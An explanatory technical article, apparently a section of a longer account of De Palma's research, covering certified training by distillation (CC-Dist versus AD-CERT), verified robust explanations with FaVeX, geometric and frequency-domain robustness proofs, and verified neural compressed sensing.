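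On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, N-FGSM by itself did not collapse. ForwAbs improved results slightly, while MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

### CC-Dist: learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks still have much higher standard accuracy than certifiably trained ones, so De Palma's 2026 paper uses them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. His method, CC-Dist, trains the student with CC-IBP and adds a penalty for differing from a teacher with the same CNN-7 architecture.

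CC-Dist compares the teacher's and student's features, the values that enter each network's last layer. The teacher's features come from the unchanged image. For each student feature, the method starts with the value at the attacked input and builds a range that extends part of the way to IBP's lower and upper limits, with α setting how far. It then squares the distance from the teacher's value to the further end of this range.

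Suppose a feature is 1 at the attacked input, IBP's limits are 0 and 3, and α is 0.5. The range then runs from 0.5 to 2. If the teacher's value is 1.2, the distances to the ends of the range are 0.7 and 0.8, and the penalty is the square of the larger one, 0.64. The method averages the penalties over all features, multiplies the average by 5, and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

At α = 0 the penalty depends only on the attacked input, and at α = 1 it is an upper limit on the squared distance for any allowed change. De Palma also proved that the same ranges determine the margins in CC-IBP, because the last layer is linear. Both parts of the loss therefore act on the same quantities.

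The table shows his averages over six training runs, with CC-IBP before the arrow and CC-Dist after it. He measured empirical accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Empirical accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
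| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

At 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy is larger than the variation between runs. SortNet achieves the best certified accuracy at that radius, 40.39%, with a specialised architecture that limits how quickly its outputs can change. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at such radii.

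Distillation makes training slower. On CIFAR-10, training the teacher adds a modest amount of time, but on TinyImageNet total training time rises by almost 70%. Verification also takes longer. De Palma estimates that verifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours for CC-Dist and 20 for CC-IBP.

#### Teacher and student compared

The student is far easier to verify than its teacher. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for the student and only 1.2% for the teacher. But on the full test set, the teacher had higher standard accuracy (88.23% against 81.55%) and higher empirical accuracy (73.26% against 70.71%). The teacher may well be robust on many images that the verifier couldn't certify within the limit of 600 seconds each.

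At 8/255, the student's standard accuracy was 55.13%, while the teacher's was 78.16%. Distillation recovers only a small part of this difference.

The teacher has to be robust itself. When De Palma used a teacher trained on ordinary images, the student's standard accuracy hardly changed, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher was more accurate than the CNN-7 teacher but produced a worse student, although De Palma had trained it for fewer passes through the data.

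### AD-CERT: a competing way to distil

A few months later, a group at Queen's University Belfast proposed distilling the network's output scores instead of its features. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which has the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α · IBP loss.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. Minimizing it trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged one. The KL divergence replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP, which keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher sets a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the student's target margin between them is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9.

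The AD-CERT loss is not strictly expressive, because its value at α = 0 need not be below the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues nevertheless found that AD-CERT certified more images than CC-Dist when both methods used the same teacher, settings and verifier. The next table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, first for this common setup and then for each paper's main results for its own method.

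| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, common setup | CC-Dist, common setup | AD-CERT, published | CC-Dist, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

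In the common setup, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.40 points in certified accuracy at 2/255. With De Palma's own figures for CC-Dist, that lead shrinks to about half a point, while CC-Dist leads by more than two points in standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist's settings and teacher could narrow the gap. They ran CC-Dist with the settings chosen for AD-CERT, although the most important ones match De Palma's, and they see the teacher as the main remaining difference.

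The 59.80% is also lower than what De Palma obtained from CC-IBP without a teacher, which suggests that the common setup did not suit CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues tested both methods with four different teachers, and AD-CERT certified more images each time. However, they ran this comparison only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the gap was about one point.

The AD-CERT paper suggests that CC-Dist may constrain the student too much, because it uses IBP bounds in the distillation penalty as well as in the main loss. De Palma's own tests give this little support at a perturbation radius of 2/255. When he removed the IBP bounds from the penalty, certified accuracy was 64.22%, slightly below the 64.60% of the full method. Another version, which distilled output scores, certified 63.65%. But it compared the teacher's scores with margins that already included IBP bounds, whereas AD-CERT compares them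 only with the student's scores on the attacked image.

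## Verifying explanations and other properties

A proof of local robustness shows that a prediction is stable, but not which parts of the input the prediction depends on. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, presented at the programming conference ECOOP in 2026, De Palma, Greta Dolcetti and Caterina Urban use many such proofs to identify those parts. De Palma has also helped verify networks against other image changes, such as rotation, and prove that a network solves a mathematical problem correctly.

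### Robust explanations

A robust explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, for which the following holds: if they stay unchanged, changing the other features by up to ε cannot alter the predicted class. Many other explanation methods use the network's gradients to pick out important pixels, but do not provide this guarantee.

The set of all pixels is always a robust explanation because it leaves nothing to vary, so a useful explanation has to be small. An explanation is optimal if freeing any one of its features, along with all the features outside the explanation, would allow the class to change.

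The simplest way to compute an explanation is to go through the features in order. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the class can change when that feature varies together with all the invariants found so far. If the verifier proves that the class can't change, the feature is an invariant and also varies in later checks. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature becomes part of the explanation and stays fixed.

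This produces an optimal explanation only if the verifier always reaches an answer. In practice each check has a time limit, and the explanation also includes any feature for which the verifier runs out of time, even though that feature may be irrelevant. On CNN-7, the network from the certified training experiments, the explanations for three handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset averaged 452 of 784 pixels, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of the included pixels.

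### Invariants, counterfactuals and unknowns

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose a "verifier-optimal" robust explanation, which distinguishes timeouts from counterexamples. Features are invariants if the verifier proves they can vary safely, counterfactuals if it finds a counterexample, and unknowns if it reaches no answer. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. Unknown features stay free to vary in later checks, whereas the standard method fixes them.

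The paper illustrates this with a small network trained on breast cancer data. The input has nine features, with values from 0.2 to 1, and each can change by up to ε = 0.6.

| Feature | Standard method | Verifier-optimal method |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅ | invariant | invariant |
| x₆ | counterexample, now fixed | counterfactual, now fixed |
| x₇ | timeout, now fixed | unknown, still free to vary |
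| x₈ | invariant | counterfactual |
| x₉ | timeout | counterfactual |

The standard explanation consists of x₆, x₇ and x₉, and only x₆ has a counterexample. The new explanation also includes x₈, but the verifier has found a counterexample for each of the four except x₇.

The two results for x₈ are consistent. With x₇ fixed, the verifier proved that x₈ and the first five features could vary without altering the class. When x₇ could also vary, the verifier found a change that altered it. A counterfactual feature might therefore be able to change the prediction only in combination with features whose own role is unknown.

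Keeping the unknowns free makes further invariants hard to find, because any later proof would also have to cover x₇ and so would settle the check on which the verifier had already timed out. This mattered little in the experiments, where the new explanations were less than 3% larger than the standard ones.

### The FaVeX algorithm

An image has hundreds of pixels, so a single explanation can take hundreds of checks. The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, speeds up the process for both definitions. It runs on the OVAL framework with α-β-CROWN bounds.

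FaVeX first orders the features. For each one, it computes a lower bound on the smallest logit margin when only that feature varies. It starts with the features that have the highest bounds, since these are the most likely invariants, and checks them in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, every feature in it becomes an invariant after one check. If not, FaVeX halves the batch and tries again. Batch checks get a tenth of the normal time limit.

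An earlier method, VeriX+, uses this kind of binary search throughout. FaVeX stops using it once a batch of one feature fails, and checks the remaining features one at a time, because by then long runs of invariants are unlikely and most batch checks would be wasted.

FaVeX also reuses the case splits from branch-and-bound. Consecutive checks often differ by a single feature, so the verifier tends to split on the same neurons again. In one check from the nine-feature example, it splits on one neuron, then on a second neuron where the first is off. FaVeX stores the three resulting cases and starts the next check from them. This is safe because the cases cover every on/off combination of the two neurons, whichever inputs can vary. FaVeX still has to recompute the bounds for the new range of inputs.

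Finally, FaVeX narrows the search for counterexamples. Even a failed attack usually ends at an input that is close to changing class. If an ordinary attack fails on the next check, FaVeX goes back to that earlier input and changes only the newly freed feature. It runs 128 of these searches in parallel.

The table shows the average number of seconds per image as the team added each technique to binary search. FC-50x2 is a small network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Its column covers 100 traffic sign images from the GTSRB dataset and uses the standard definition. The CNN-7 columns cover three images each and use the new definition.

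| Method | FC-50x2, GTSRB | CNN-7, MNIST | CNN-7, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 | 7,980 | 6,869 |
| Binary search | 477 | 9,165 | 8,284 |
| + reuse of case splits | 275 | 9,116 | 8,231 |
| + restricted search | 55 | 5,407 | 8,305 |
| + switch to single features (FaVeX) | 30 | 4,447 | 6,533 |

On the small network, FaVeX was almost 16 times as fast as binary search, mostly because of case reuse and the restricted search. The explanations stayed the same size, about 287 pixels.

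Case reuse saved less than 1% of the time on CNN-7. The paper attributes this to the network's 230,000 ReLUs, which make it unlikely that a split from one check will help in the next. On CIFAR-10 the restricted search did not help either, and FaVeX took only 5% less time than checking one feature at a time. On MNIST, FaVeX took 44% less time and found 207 counterfactuals per image instead of 142.

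### What the new definition adds

On CNN-7 with CIFAR-10, the new definition saved far more time than the algorithm did. When the team ran FaVeX with both definitions, switching to the new one cut the average time per image from 25,487 seconds (about seven hours) to 6,533 (under two hours), and the number of counterfactuals rose from 0 to 467. A check ends as soon as it finds a counterexample, but an inconclusive check can run for its full 60 seconds. These averages come from only three images, but the results were similar for ten images on a smaller convolutional network, CNN-3, where the time fell from 8,984 seconds to 1,151 and the counterfactuals rose from 0 to 210.

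The explanations are still large. On CNN-7, they averaged 733 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and the counterfactuals alone covered almost half the image. The radius of 16/255 was eight times the network's training radius, which probably made invariants harder to find.

The labels also depend on the order of the checks. When the team ordered the pixels with IBP bounds instead of α-CROWN bounds, the number of counterfactuals rose to 513 and the time fell to 5,100 seconds. The paper shows a handwritten digit on which the counterfactual pixels point to a recognisable change of shape, but the team measured only time and size, not whether the explanations help people. Like any local proof, an explanation covers only one image and radius. A pixel labelled unknown may still be irrelevant.

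### Rotations and other image changes

Local robustness lets each pixel change independently by a small amount. Rotating a picture changes many pixels by large amounts, but in a coordinated way. A radius large enough to include the rotated picture would also include many images that no rotation can produce, so the proof would usually fail.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), Batten, Zheng and colleagues, including De Palma and Lomuscio, studied robustness to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They treated each pixel's value as a function of the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of rotation. An earlier method, DeepG, bounded this function with one straight line above and one below. Batten and colleagues allowed several lines on each side and used two in their experiments.

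Suppose a pixel's value is |t| as the angle t goes from −1 to 1 degree. No single line below this curve is tighter than the flat line at 0. The line above is at 1, so the area between them is 2. With two lines below, −t and t, the lower bound matches the curve exactly and the area falls to 1. The verifier then has fewer impossible images to rule out.

The method fits the lines to randomly sampled points on the curve. A line may still cross the curve between samples, so the method also computes how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If the gap can change by at most 2 per degree and every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a sample, a line that is safe at the samples can be wrong by at most 0.1 elsewhere. Moving the line by that amount makes it safe everywhere. Where the possible error is too large, the method splits the range and samples again.

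The team tested the bounds on 50 MNIST images with VENUS, a complete verifier. On a small convolutional network, the share of images verified rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, from 18% to 50% for shearing, and from 0% to 32% for translation. On a six-layer fully connected network, the verifier proved robustness for at most 2% of images with either kind of bound.

The gains over DeepG's published results came partly from the verifier. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, DeepG had certified 54.2% of images, while VENUS certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two. The team had divided this task into four smaller ranges, where the curves are straighter and a second line helps less.

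With single lines as bounds, the verifier reported counterexamples for 80% of images on a two-layer network under shearing, but with the tighter bounds it proved 26% robust. These figures add up to more than 100%, so if both tests used the same images, some of the counterexamples were images that the looser bounds allowed but shearing could not produce. A proof of robustness is valid even with loose bounds, but it covers only transformations computed from a stored image. A camera that actually tilts may also record changes in perspective and lighting.

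In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) have since improved this type of bound for the same four transformations. Their tool, Super-DeepG, runs on GPUs, and they report that it is more precise and faster than prior work.

De Palma and Lomuscio also worked with Harleen Hanspal on changes to an image's frequencies, which range from broad shifts in brightness to fine grain. The method in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) lets the user set limits on these frequencies and adds layers in front of the network that turn them back into pixels. This conversion is linear, so existing verifiers can compute bounds through it. Using the same limits in certified training increased verified robustness by up to 50%. IEEE (2025) lists the paper under a workshop on unexpected hazards in autonomous driving. The proofs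 cover only the frequencies and strengths that the user chooses. For a shift from day to night, the verifier could prove robustness only to small changes.

### Networks that are always correct

A network can be robust around an image and still misclassify it, and nobody can specify the correct label for every possible photograph. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a mathematical problem with an exact answer. De Palma worked on the paper with his usual co-authors from DeepMind.

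Compressed sensing recovers a list of n numbers from fewer than n measurements, each a weighted sum of the numbers, which is possible because most of the numbers are zero. In the main experiments, exactly five numbers were non-zero, each between a known minimum and 1. The network only has to identify which positions are non-zero, since solving linear equations then gives the values. It outputs one score per position, and a proof has to show that every score has the right sign for every valid list.

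The team trained the networks on the hardest lists it could find, using the IBP-R penalty to make the networks easier to verify. With 50 numbers, there are about 2.1 million ways to choose the five non-zero positions, too many to check separately. The verifier must find the lowest value a weighted sum can take across all these choices. It does this by calculating the lowest contribution each number could make if it were non-zero, then adding the five smallest. For example, suppose the weights are 2, −1, 0.5 and −3, and exactly two numbers are non-zero, each between 0.5 and 1. The lowest contributions are 1, −1, 0.25 and −3, and the two smallest add up to −4.

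When this bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem by choosing the next non-zero position. Splitting on whether one position is zero would work badly, because one of the two cases would still contain about 90% of the combinations.

The team fully verified every network it tested for lists of 30, 40 and 50 numbers. Verification took seconds to hours. It was harder with fewer measurements and faster when the team trained the measurement weights together with the network. The team also verified a smaller network for lists of 15 numbers, although four of its nine measurements recorded only whether a sum exceeded a threshold.

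Bunel and colleagues' network correctly recovers every valid list of 30 numbers from 15 measurements, while they found one such list that basis pursuit, a standard method, recovers incorrectly. However, basis pursuit does not use the known minimum size of the non-zero numbers, and they concede that experts could design a better conventional method that does.

A trained network recovers the non-zero positions in 0.27 milliseconds on a GPU, so the long verification can be worthwhile if the same measurements are repeated many times. But any change to the measurement weights or the length of the list requires a new network and a new proof. The proofs also assume a known number of non-zero values and exact measurements, so they do not cover noisy data.
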